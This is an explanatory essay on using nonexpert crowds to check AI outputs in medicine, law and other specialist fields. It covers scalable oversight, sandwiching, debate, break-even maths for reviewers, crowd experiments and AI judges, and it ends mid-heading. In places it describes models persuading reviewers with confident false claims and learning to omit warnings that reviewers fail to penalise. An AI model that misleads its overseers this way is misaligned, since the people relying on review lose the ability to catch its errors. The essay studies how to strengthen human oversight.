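# Recruiting nonexpert crowds to oversee AI outputs in specialist domains

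## What it means for nonexperts to oversee specialist AI work

Nonexpert oversight of AI means that people without training or credentials in a field check what AI systems produce in it. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin is due to have a hernia operation and asks a language model how to manage the tablets. The model answers that the patient should stop them five days before surgery and restart within a day afterwards. A paid reviewer who has never studied medicine must accept or reject that answer. The advice reads well, and a quick search turns up hospital leaflets with the same advice. But a mechanical heart valve changes the risk of stopping warfarin, and a patient who has one may need a different plan. The answer doesn't mention valves, and a reviewer who doesn't know that they matter has no particular reason to notice the omission.

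Doctors are scarce and expensive. People without credentials cost less, and some of them may judge AI outputs well enough if an employer tests them, keeps those who do well and gives them a task they can do.

### Where the verdict goes

A developer may use the reviewer's verdict as a training signal, to make the model more likely to give answers that reviewers accept. A research group may use it in an evaluation, counting accepted answers to measure how good the model is. A hospital may withhold each answer until a reviewer approves it.

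Reviewers' mistakes spread furthest in training, because the model learns from them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, pointed out that a system that learns from human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. If reviewers keep approving confident dosage advice that omits the exceptions, the model will learn to omit them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness when work is hard to supervise and has no crisp test of success. Mistakes do less harm in evaluation, because researchers who know how often their reviewers wrongly accept and wrongly reject answers can correct the overall score. That correction doesn't help when reviewers check answers before use, because a bad answer they miss reaches a patient.

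The task designer also chooses what to ask reviewers for. The simplest request is a verdict of right or wrong. Another is a preference between two answers. If the warfarin reviewer saw a second answer that added a warning about heart valves, they might well pick it without knowing any cardiology, simply because it raises something the other one missed. But a reviewer who can only state a preference can't report that both answers are wrong. A designer can also ask reviewers to locate the error, which could be a false sentence, a missing exception or a faulty line of code. This takes longer and demands more of reviewers, but it gives a doctor or programmer something specific to confirm. Irving and Askell also suggested asking which answer people prefer in light of a stated argument, because they thought preferences given without one may be less accurate.

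### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems that know more about the task than their supervisors do. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. These methods are meant to replace a judgement that is too hard for a person with easier ones. An AI assistant might help the reviewer, or two models might argue opposite sides while the reviewer decides which won. *Cognitive Science* assumes throughout that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory know, even when no reviewer can see it at the time.

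In 2019, Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, asked whether people are good enough judges for this kind of oversight to work. They focused on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human picks the winner. They suspected, though they called it only an intuition, that debate would correct a judge's errors if the judge was above some level of ability and magnify them otherwise. In one of their informal trials, two human debaters argued over whether two classes of computing problem, P and BPP, are probably equal (roughly, whether randomness lets a computer solve more problems quickly). The lay judge sided with the debater who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't know this and so couldn't correct it. In the next trial, they let the judge ask questions.

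An experiment on judges needs cases where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, turned that requirement into a general design called sandwiching. It uses a model that is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group supervises the model, with whatever help the researchers can devise, and the researchers test whether that group can reproduce the more capable group's judgements. For example, people who cannot program would supervise a coding model, people who know little economics or physics would supervise long answers in those subjects, and people who speak only French or only English, perhaps with a dictionary, would supervise a translator. In Cotra's opening example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, seemed to her capable of giving better health advice than strangers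 on Reddit or Facebook, but it did not reliably do so.

Cotra listed several kinds of help that might close the gap. Models could explain technical terms or fetch papers, researchers could split a problem among many people, and a model could explain its answer in simpler language. She also suggested studying how to train the human workers and how to separate their good judgements from their mistakes. Selecting reviewers by their record is one way to do the latter. In the discussion below her post, she endorsed a strict rule that experts should take no part in the training process and contribute no data to it. Experts who took part would supply the knowledge that the nonexperts are supposed to manage without. Bowman and colleagues tried a version of the design with language models in 2022.

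One commenter doubted that the problem was new or likely to be solved. When a business owner hires a lawyer to draft a contract, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. People have faced this for centuries, the commenter wrote, and an owner who also knew contract law would still usually end up with a better contract. That seems right, though owners do get by, partly by asking around about a lawyer's past work. Another reader worried instead that the task would be too easy, because a model could learn to give expert medical advice by training on a corpus of it. But that approach still relies on experts to write the corpus, and it helps only where one exists.

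Sandwiching also requires experts who are better than the model. In a 2026 workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that AI systems increasingly exceed human performance in areas such as competition mathematics and coding. Where they do, no experts are left to score the results. Cotra foresaw this problem and guessed that techniques that worked in sandwiching would have a good chance of still working once models surpassed the experts. That guess is reasonable but hard to check without people who can outperform the model.

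### Credentials, knowledge and skill at judging

Arguments about who should review AI outputs tend to conflate credentials, domain knowledge and skill at judging. A credential is a licence or degree that an institution grants. Domain knowledge is what a person knows about the subject under review. Skill at judging is how often the person's verdicts are right, which an employer can learn only by measuring it. Employers usually do this by mixing in answer-key items, which are test cases whose right answers they already have, and scoring the reviewer on them. A reviewer's score over time is the reviewer's track record.

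A nonexpert is someone without expertise in the field of the output, whatever their general ability. A chemist who reviews contracts is a nonexpert, and so is a careful proofreader with no medical knowledge who checks an AI's advice about warfarin. Given ten minutes and a search engine, the proofreader might still find an exception missing from that advice. Someone who has taken warfarin for twenty years because of a heart valve would spot it at once, despite having no credential. A medical licence doesn't guarantee the relevant knowledge, since a dermatologist may not have managed anyone's warfarin for twenty years.

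The best-known evidence that measured skill can be a better guide than credentials comes from forecasting. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and better than many professional forecasters, and they stayed accurate over years. Brief training in probability improved forecasters in general, and the gain was still there one to two years later. Irving and Askell proposed looking for "superjudges" of AI in the same way. They added that domain expertise may be quite different from what makes a good judge, and that expert political forecasters may do worse than nonexperts, although other evidence suggests that expertise reduces bias.

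Forecasting differs from medicine in two ways that may limit the analogy. Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, so forecasters build up a record without anyone grading them, whereas somebody has to pay an expert to write the answer key for a medical question. Forecasting also draws on news that anyone can read, while medicine has more facts that a clever outsider would not think to look up, like the one about heart valves. Irving and Askell left open whether skill at judging transfers from one domain to another, but they hoped that the ability to weigh an argument might transfer even where expertise does not.

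Employers blur the categories too. DataAnnotation, a company that pays people to review AI outputs, admits legal reviewers through an assessment of about thirty minutes and tells applicants that they need no résumé. Although this resembles selection by measured skill, the assessment also tests legal knowledge, because applicants must apply the correct legal standards. DataAnnotation's *Train AI, Shape the Future of Law* addresses law students, practising attorneys, legal academics and judicial clerks. Nobody could tell from a good score alone how much reflects legal knowledge and how much reflects judging skill.

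### Rival answers to the staffing question

The companies that supply reviewers mostly argue for credentialed experts. Scale AI's *The People Behind the Models* (2026) reports that 84% of its contributors hold advanced degrees or professional credentials, and argues that the standard for evaluation rises as models become more capable. DataAnnotation describes its legal reviewers as catching errors that machines miss, such as invented statutes and misapplied standards of review. Both companies have an interest in praising expert labour because they sell it, but their argument still has force. A reviewer who doesn't know the difference between persuasive authority and binding precedent is unlikely to notice when a model mistakes the first for the second.

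Irving and Askell represent the second answer, which is to find people who judge well and trust their measured record over their credentials. They wrote that it is not obvious in advance that good filters for judges exist, and that any filter would need to be checked for bias in the judges it selects.

The remaining option is an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. The founders of Sampura Research, a new nonprofit that studies human oversight, say that most research in the field already uses language models in place of human judges, both because this makes experiments cheaper and faster and because many researchers expect people to play a shrinking part as AI matches or exceeds them on most tasks. An AI judge also has textbook knowledge of specialist fields such as cardiology. But it may have been trained on the same texts as the model it grades and may share its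 blind spots, in which case its agreement adds little evidence that an output is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the related argument that debate and similar protocols have no good way to add up correlated evidence. Human reviewers also make many mistakes, but theirs are more likely to differ from those of the model being graded.

### Who does the work now, and what it pays

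AI companies have shifted their spending towards workers with professional credentials. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news portal whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", explains how this happened. Early chatbots depended on thousands of workers who wrote model answers and rated the chatbots' replies. By 2025 people in the industry feared that progress would stall, because chatbots trained on such ratings sounded clever but were still unreliable. Software was the exception, since a computer can run code to see whether it works, but there is no such test for a financial analysis. To create tests for other fields, AI companies paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their own field.

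In November 2025 Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) compared Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, the firms that recruit these professionals, to an Uber for AI-training talent. Mercor pays out more than $1.5 million a day, according to *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, Slashdot's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. By February 2026 about 30,000 people, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths, were working for Mercor by the hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The change is far from complete, since PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported in October that experts made up only 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

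The broadest source on pay is *The AI Training Rate Card*, in which the job board AITraining.jobs calculates the median advertised rate on each platform. Figures for generalists are harder to find. The $15 figure below comes from *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting vendor's blog post updated in April 2026, and deserves less weight than the rest.

| Reviewer | Advertised hourly pay (US dollars) | Source and date |
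|---|---|---|
| Generalist, entry level | 15 | Lu, April 2026 |
| Doctors and nurses | Platform medians from 37 to 180 | AITraining.jobs, 4 December 2026 |
| Lawyers | Platform medians from 20 to 141 | AITraining.jobs, 4 December 2026 |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to 400 | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Software and IT workers | Platform medians from 30 to 110 | AITraining.jobs, 4 December 2026 |
| Software engineers | Up to 120 | PYMNTS, October 2026 |

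These are advertised rates, and actual pay may differ. Rates vary widely within each profession. An hour of medical review costs as much as twelve generalist hours at the highest platform median and about two and a half at the lowest. The cheapest legal platform advertises only five dollars more than the generalist rate. Rates vary partly because platforms hire in different places, but among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform in law, medicine and finance still advertises 12.5 times the rate of the worst-paying one. How much a nonexpert crowd saves therefore depends heavily on which experts it replaces and how many nonexperts must look at each case.

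The work is also unsteady. 凤凰网 reports on a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, whose first Mercor project stopped two days after she started and ended for good a few days later. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the same precariousness among workers whose rates reach $150 an hour or more. This makes it harder to select reviewers by track record, because two days is too short to build one.

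### Human supervision as a bottleneck

In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal, Irving and colleagues at the AI Security Institute and elsewhere argued that the human side of AI alignment deserves far more study than it gets. They point out that developers rely on human judgement at every stage, from curating data to auditing finished systems and monitoring them in use. Two of the five bottlenecks they name in human supervision bear directly on nonexpert reviewers: limited attention and throughput, and "expertise-limited verification", the difficulty of checking work that one could not have done. The other three are biased judgement, contested values and weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, which also affect experts such as doctors and lawyers.

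In its research agenda, AISI proposes experiments on whether it helps to weight reviewers by their confidence or calibration, pool their answers, let them talk to each other first, or let them question the model. It also describes how auditors who see a long run of outputs, nearly all of them fine, find it hard to stay alert for the rare bad one, a problem that credentials would not obviously solve.

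Sampura Research was set up to work on such questions. Its founders left Google DeepMind to start it, with an initial $11 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, of which $7 million is for the first year and $4 million is in pledges. They are hiring in London and plan to spend their first six months building better judges, meaning people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess whether an AI's behaviour is correct and aligned. They expect people to have strengths that complement AI for many years, which experiments on human and AI teams can test. They also want a public leaderboard on which judges of every kind compete. A reader of their announcement asked how they would obtain the right answers for the leaderboard, and could see no way except a great deal of manual human labour. The reader also pointed out that reasonable people could disagree about the verdict on some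 of the planned topics, such as cultural bias.

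## Checking that reviewers do better than trusting the model

A reviewer who accepts every answer a model gives is right exactly as often as the model. If the model's advice on warfarin is correct 90% of the time, this reviewer scores 90% without reading any of it. A second reviewer who catches half of the model's mistakes might score 89%, because they also wrongly reject slightly more good answers than the number of mistakes they catch. The first reviewer ranks higher on overall accuracy, even though they caught no mistakes and the employer gained nothing by paying them.

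Deference means accepting the model's answer because the model gave it. Someone who knows less than the model and can't check its answer will usually do best by deferring. Because deference costs nothing, review is worth paying for only if it gives better results.

### Catch rate, false rejection rate and the break-even condition

An employer can tell the two reviewers apart by scoring each one separately on the outputs the model got wrong and the outputs it got right. The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who always defers scores 0% on both, and one who rejects everything scores 100% on both. Measuring the catch rate requires many answer-key items that the model got wrong. Fifty random outputs from a model that is right 90% of the time will include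 only about five errors, which is too few to distinguish a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use two related measures, which they express as shares of all items. Opportunity is the share of items on which the human is right and the model wrong. Risk is the share on which the model is right and the human wrong. If *a* is the model's accuracy, then:

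opportunity = (1 − *a*) × catch rate

risk = *a* × false rejection rate

Now take a question with two options, where rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one. The reviewer can end up right by accepting a correct answer, which happens on a share *a* × (1 − false rejection rate) of all items, or by rejecting a wrong one, which happens on a share (1 − *a*) × catch rate. Adding the two gives:

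reviewer's accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × catch rate − *a* × false rejection rate

Deferring would give an accuracy of *a*. Review therefore helps only if

(1 − *a*) × catch rate > *a* × false rejection rate

which is to say, only if opportunity exceeds risk.

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer catches 40% of its mistakes while rejecting only 5% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and the reviewer catches 40 of them, which raises accuracy by 4.0 percentage points. The other 900 are right and the reviewer rejects 45 of them, which lowers accuracy by 4.5 points. Paying for the 1,000 reviews therefore reduces accuracy from 90.0% to 89.5%.

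Reviewers find it harder to do better than trusting the model as the model improves, because there are more good answers to reject by mistake and fewer bad ones to catch.

| Model accuracy | Correct outputs for each wrong one | False rejection rate at which a 40% catch rate breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 13.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

If a reviewer works alone, ignores the model, and makes mistakes unrelated to the model's, their catch rate equals their accuracy and their false rejection rate equals their error rate. They then pass this test exactly when they are more accurate than the model. Less accurate reviewers can still help, but only if they overrule the model just when they have a particular reason to think it is wrong.

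Overall accuracy also doesn't show how much human and model mistakes overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that two equally accurate sources may fail on almost the same items, in which case neither can correct the other. The overlap was smaller in their experiments. Panels of three people were slightly less accurate than Anthropic's Sonnet model, but on 12.7% of items, the panels were right and Sonnet was wrong.

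### Sending rejections to an expert

Few specialist outputs are a choice between two options, so a reviewer who rejects the warfarin advice has not supplied better advice. A hospital would probably pass the rejected answer to a doctor rather than give patients the opposite advice.

Suppose the same reviewer, with a catch rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 5%, sends rejected answers to a doctor who is always right. The doctor sees 85 answers out of 1,000, corrects the 40 bad ones and reinstates the 45 good ones, which raises accuracy from 90.0% to 94.0%. False rejections then waste the doctor's time but don't reduce accuracy. A doctor who is right only 90% of the time would still raise accuracy to about 93.2%.

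The employer then needs to know how much expert time it takes to catch each mistake. If the doctor checked 85 answers at random, about eight or nine would be wrong, whereas 40 of the 85 answers that the reviewer rejected are wrong. The reviewer therefore helps the doctor catch almost five times as many mistakes in the same time, and the employer can weigh that against the cost of 1,000 nonexpert reviews. The 60 wrong answers that the reviewer accepted still reach patients.

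How suspicious reviewers should be also depends on what happens to the answers they reject. Suppose a more suspicious reviewer catches 60% of mistakes and rejects 15% of correct answers. If each rejection reverses the model's answer, accuracy drops to 82.5%. If each rejected answer goes to an infallible doctor, accuracy rises to 96.0%, though the doctor must now look at 195 answers. If employers don't tell reviewers what happens to rejected answers, reviewers have to guess how suspicious to be.

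### The first sandwiching experiment

In the best-known experiments on nonexpert oversight, the participant made the final decision, so the stricter condition applies to them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first of these, run at Anthropic to test whether Cotra's sandwiching design, then untried, could work with existing models. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant trained on human feedback to be helpful.

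Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which need specialised knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of short stories about 5,000 words long. The researchers allowed five minutes for each QuALITY question so that participants could not read the whole story and had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

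The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each task, and paid them at least $20 an hour. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting freely with the model, then a different 100 without any help, including web search. Bowman and colleagues also tested the model without a human, first by asking it each question directly, and then by having it reason step by step 20 times and keeping the best attempt.

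| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, pooled vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The fair comparison is between reviewers and the best-prompted model, since an employer who planned to trust the model would also prompt it carefully. Participants who used the model scored about ten points higher than the best-prompted model alone on both tasks.

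The reviewers described their strategies in their notes. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model on facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions and specific facts before asking about the whole question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't bias them. Some asked the model whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation between options, to see whether its answers contradicted each other. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

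Bowman and colleagues listed several reasons for caution. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which wouldn't happen in real oversight, although their accuracy hardly improved between the first half of the work and the second. The researchers also dropped one of the five participants on each of the two tasks, because these two people scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model. That was reasonable in an experiment about people who know less than the model, but an employer recruiting on track record would have wanted to keep them.

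Participants were also overconfident. Their pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but was right on only 81% of those. Some participants accepted false claims because the model stated them confidently and the participants had no way to check. Bowman and colleagues did not think that chatting with a model would be enough to oversee more capable systems.

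### How much the participants already knew

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found a less flattering explanation for part of the gain. On MMLU, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Participants did best when they sent none. In a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model, the gap was wider, at 3.6 against 5.8. If cross-examining the model were the main source of the gain, one would expect longer conversations to go with better answers.

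Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The transcripts can't prove this, because hard questions would produce both long conversations and wrong answers whatever strategy people used. But a rough calculation shows that this strategy would have been enough to produce their scores. If participants knew 43% of the MMLU answers and guessed the rest with a one-in-four chance, they would score about 57% alone, as they did. If they instead copied the model on the questions they didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those, they would score about 76%, close to the real participants' 75.4%. This assumes that the model does as well on the questions people don't know as on those they do, which is generous, so the real participants may also have needed some skill at questioning.

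A participant who follows this strategy has a catch rate of 43% and a false rejection rate of zero, which easily meets the break-even condition. But the participant never evaluates the model's output, and the whole gain comes from general knowledge that the model lacked in 2022. A nonexpert checking surgical advice has little knowledge that the model lacks, and newer models have fewer gaps in general knowledge that a nonexpert could fill.

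The strategy doesn't explain the results on QuALITY. Participants couldn't have known the stories in advance, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the number of messages and accuracy. But participants had the story in front of them and could check a quotation against it in seconds. Reviewers can verify answers this way without credentials whenever the evidence is in a document they can search and understand.

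### Two tests in law, medicine and Lojban

To test how people do without prior knowledge, Recchia's team ran two experiments on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language that very few people have learned. Every question had two options, so the break-even condition applies directly. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, describes both experiments in detail.

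In Study 1, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four questions, one from each subject. They gave a first guess, talked to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. The researchers passed on the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful, forbade web searches, and warned that the model was usually but not always right. They had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants typically spent about seven minutes on a question and earned £18.16 for the session.

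The reviewers' accuracy rose from 0.55 before they talked to the model to 0.71 afterward. The model's own accuracy was 0.75, so although the conversation helped them considerably, they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

The published figures can be used to work out why participants scored below the model. The model was wrong on 192 of the items, one for each participant, and participants got 72 of those right, a catch rate of 37.5%. To reach 0.71 overall, they must have been right on about 82% of the 576 items where the model was right, which makes the false rejection rate about 18%. Recchia and colleagues counted people who stayed at exactly fifty-fifty as wrong, so some of these rejections were indecision. Catching the model's errors added about 9 points to accuracy, but rejecting its correct answers took away about 13. With that catch rate, participants would have needed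 a false rejection rate below 12.5% to beat the model.

Even the 37.5% overstates how well participants caught the model's mistakes. When Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations, they found 20 in which the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. Another 12 were due to luck, slips or outside knowledge. For instance, four participants seemed to have given the opposite answer to the one they intended. In the remaining 40, participants had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Those 40 are about one in five of the model's mistakes. This method also depends on the model contradicting itself, so it would not catch a model that was consistently wrong.

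Half of the participants had first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option. They did better than the other half on questions the model got wrong, and they generally moved less towards its answer. But reading the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The group that read them finished at 0.73, not significantly different from the model's 0.75, while the group that didn't finished at 0.69, significantly below the model. The benefit on wrong answers came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it is, it would be most useful where rejected answers go to an expert.

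Scoring can reward reviewers for deferring to the model. Recchia and colleagues also graded participants on how well their stated probabilities matched the truth. The group without the arguments did better on this measure, even though it was worse at spotting mistakes, because its members trusted the model more confidently and the model was usually right.

Earlier reviewers had only seven minutes and no search engine, so Study 2 offered better conditions. The researchers used Upwork to recruit 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already done a small version of the task adequately. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer written by gpt-4-0613, which was right on 75% of the questions, and then researched online for about 20 minutes without using AI, recording their screens. Half of them also received six research questions that the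 same model had written to help people check its answer.

The freelancers with the research questions scored 0.73 and those without scored 0.74. Neither group beat the model. The researchers paid $17.50 a question, or more than $50 an hour for the research time, which is above the lowest platform median hourly rates for doctors and lawyers.

Searching seems to have misled participants. Afterwards they were more confident in the model's answer, including when it was wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and so trusted it more. One, unable to follow a legal question, reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. A reviewer who finds three true statements in a wrong answer has learned little, because wrong answers usually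 contain many true statements. The same was true of the reviewer who found hospital leaflets matching the warfarin advice.

The model's research questions didn't help much because most of them were poor. Experts reviewed the ones written for the 12 questions that the model got wrong, and judged that only 39% were likely to steer a nonexpert towards the right answer. In the first wave of the experiment, people who received the research questions did slightly worse than those who didn't. For the second wave, the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and changed the instructions. The difference between the groups disappeared, but the people with the research questions still only matched the model, at 0.75.

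### What the two studies leave open

Experience in medicine, law or constructed languages made no significant difference to how well participants in Study 2 did. This is weak evidence that credentials don't matter, because only 16 people reported medical experience and only 10 reported legal experience, and the researchers counted students as experienced. Their statistical model also estimated the effect of experience across all 48 questions together, so any advantage lawyers had on contract law would have been diluted by the questions on surgery and Lojban.

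Ten more freelancers did the same research without seeing the model's answer. They also averaged 0.73, though their individual scores varied much more. Their answers may still be more useful for catching the model's mistakes. People who have read the model's answer mostly end up agreeing with it, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. People who reach 0.73 on their own may well disagree with the model on many of its mistakes, and an employer could send those disagreements to an expert. The benefit depends on how much their mistakes overlap with the model's, and ten volunteers outside the randomised experiment are not enough evidence to say how large it would be.

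Both models date from 2023, and current ones are far more capable, which probably makes the reviewer's job harder. Reviewers of a more accurate model can make fewer false rejections before they do worse than trusting it, as the break-even condition shows. More accurate models also contradict themselves less often. But Recchia and colleagues tested only simple kinds of help and only two-option questions. They say that little can be concluded from their results about scalable oversight in general, and that the bias might be weaker where answers are easier to evaluate. They also didn't train reviewers on past mistakes or keep only the best reviewers, which an employer selecting by track record would do. The studies are good evidence that ordinary conscientious people with a search engine don't automatically improve on a model that is right three times out of four, but they don't show that nobody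 can.

### Questions that a search engine cannot answer

In some subjects, time and effort also can't make up for missing knowledge. In 2023 Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled nonexperts with unrestricted web access spent an average of over 30 minutes on each question and got 34% right. Blind guessing would get 25% right, so if they guessed whenever they were stuck, they found the answer to only about one question in eight.

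Specialists in the right field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions on which they later recognised their own mistakes. They therefore outscored nonexperts by at least 31 points. Because even specialists make mistakes on these questions, producing a correct answer key in a hard subject can take considerable work.

A later result with an ordinary crowd is only a little better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people recruited through Prolific questions from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialist checkers got right and most of the nonexperts got wrong. Individuals scored 38.3% and the majority vote of several people scored 44.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.2%. A crowd this far behind the model would be worth trusting with the final decision only if its members knew when they were right, which is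 hard for people who cannot follow the question.

GPQA is an extreme case for two reasons. First, its writers tried to make the questions hard to answer by searching, whereas a hospital has probably published the answer to a patient's question about warfarin. Second, the nonexperts had to find the answer from scratch, while a reviewer sees a proposed answer with its reasoning and may be able to find a flaw in it, which can be much easier than solving the problem. In Recchia's Study 2, though, people who had an answer to check did no better than the ten who worked without one.

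### Crowds compared with an AI judge

An employer who finds that a crowd adds nothing to the model may still want a second opinion, and another model is the cheapest source. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) compared a crowd with a second model while building a test of whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own lives. The test covers six kinds of behaviour, such as asking a clarifying question when a request lacks crucial information, or correcting a false claim in a user's message. OpenAI's o3 model scored each response, starting at ten points and deducting points for faults on a written list.

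To check o3's scores, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 Prolific workers score 900 of the same responses. About five workers scored each response, using materials as close as possible to o3's. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. Agreement with the workers' average score was 0.583 for o3, while an individual worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.320.

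So o3 predicted the crowd's average opinion better than a single member of the crowd did. For an employer choosing between one crowdworker and one AI judge, that favours the AI judge, at least on this kind of task. But the experiment scored o3 by how close it came to the average of several people, so it can't show whether o3 is better than that average. Individual ratings are also noisy, and the usual reason for hiring several people is that averaging their ratings removes much of the noise.

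Agreement also doesn't show that a judgment is right. If workers and o3 both rate confident, well-organised answers highly, they will agree on such an answer even when it is false. Sturgeon and colleagues write that crowdworkers are "not a source of ground truth". When o3 and the workers disagreed, the researchers tended to side with o3, and they thought the workers might have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time. This is some evidence that o3 was right, but the researchers had also written the list of faults that it applied. Other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed with one another more closely than o3 did with people, with values between about 0.72 and 0.80. The models may judge well, or they may only share blind spots.

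An AI judge needs the same test as a human reviewer, which measures its catch rate and false rejection rate against independently established answers. HumanAgencyBench couldn't provide such answers because people reasonably disagree about what supporting someone's agency involves. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend that future studies include people with relevant expertise, such as professional teachers to assess how well an assistant encourages learning.

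## Testing candidates and selecting on their record

Most of the people in these experiments needed little more than a good rating on a recruitment platform to take part. Recchia and colleagues, for example, required an approval rate of at least 97% on Prolific for their first study, and the 192 participants still did worse than the model. Employers can be more selective by testing candidates on answers that experts have already checked, hiring the best, and continuing to score them as they work.

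### From platform filter to continued scoring

Screening usually starts with a platform filter, which admits only workers with enough completed jobs and a high enough approval rate. Candidates then take a qualification test, ideally a paid one. Those who pass begin a trial period, in which the employer checks much of their work and gives feedback. After that, the employer keeps scoring them by mixing items with known answers into their ordinary work.

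Few published datasets report all of this. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. About 300 of them used human annotators to label, write or check text.

| Measure | Share of publications with human annotators that report it |
|---|---|
| Platform filter | 26% |
| Qualification test | 18% |
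| Training | 18% |
| Answer-key items during the work | 9% |
| Removing poor annotators | 13% |

Just over half (52%) reported no filter, test, training or other management of their annotators, though some probably did more than they reported. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 2,667 annotation tasks from 2018 to 2025, found that papers often describe how they recruited annotators but leave out training, pay and agreement between annotators, especially in studies that evaluate models.

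The platform filter is the most common of these measures, but there is little evidence that it works. Klie and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Kummerfeld that found no clear relation between the quality of people's work and their approval rate or number of completed jobs. High thresholds also push newcomers into badly paid jobs to build their numbers. Approval mostly shows that earlier clients didn't complain, and clients who can't recognise a wrong answer have no reason to complain about it. Kummerfeld recommended qualification tests instead.

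Such tests can screen out most candidates. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers tested 230 people for a task that involved marking stretches of text, and selected 50. They paid everyone who took the test, at an average of £9.58 an hour, so they paid for about five tests for each person selected.

The trial period gives people a chance to improve. *HeQ* (2025), a set of Hebrew reading-comprehension questions, chose its question writers through a trial task, then monitored new writers closely and gave trusted ones more freedom. Most writers produced noticeably better questions after several rounds of feedback, so an early score can underrate someone who learns quickly. Scoring continues during ordinary work. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) made 5–10% of the questions in each job hidden checks and rejected any submission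 that failed them.

AI developers have published little about how they choose the people who rate their models' answers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after checking how well they agreed with its own researchers about sensitive content and which answers were better. Meta tested the people who wrote example answers for Llama 2 on their grammar, reading comprehension and grading of answers, among other things. In 2022 Anthropic picked its most prolific crowdworkers, without filtering them on any direct measure of label quality. Documentation for later models contains almost nothing on the subject. OpenAI's approach is limited in specialist fields, because agreement with a researcher is a good sign only if the researcher knows the field.

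### A test on basketball reports

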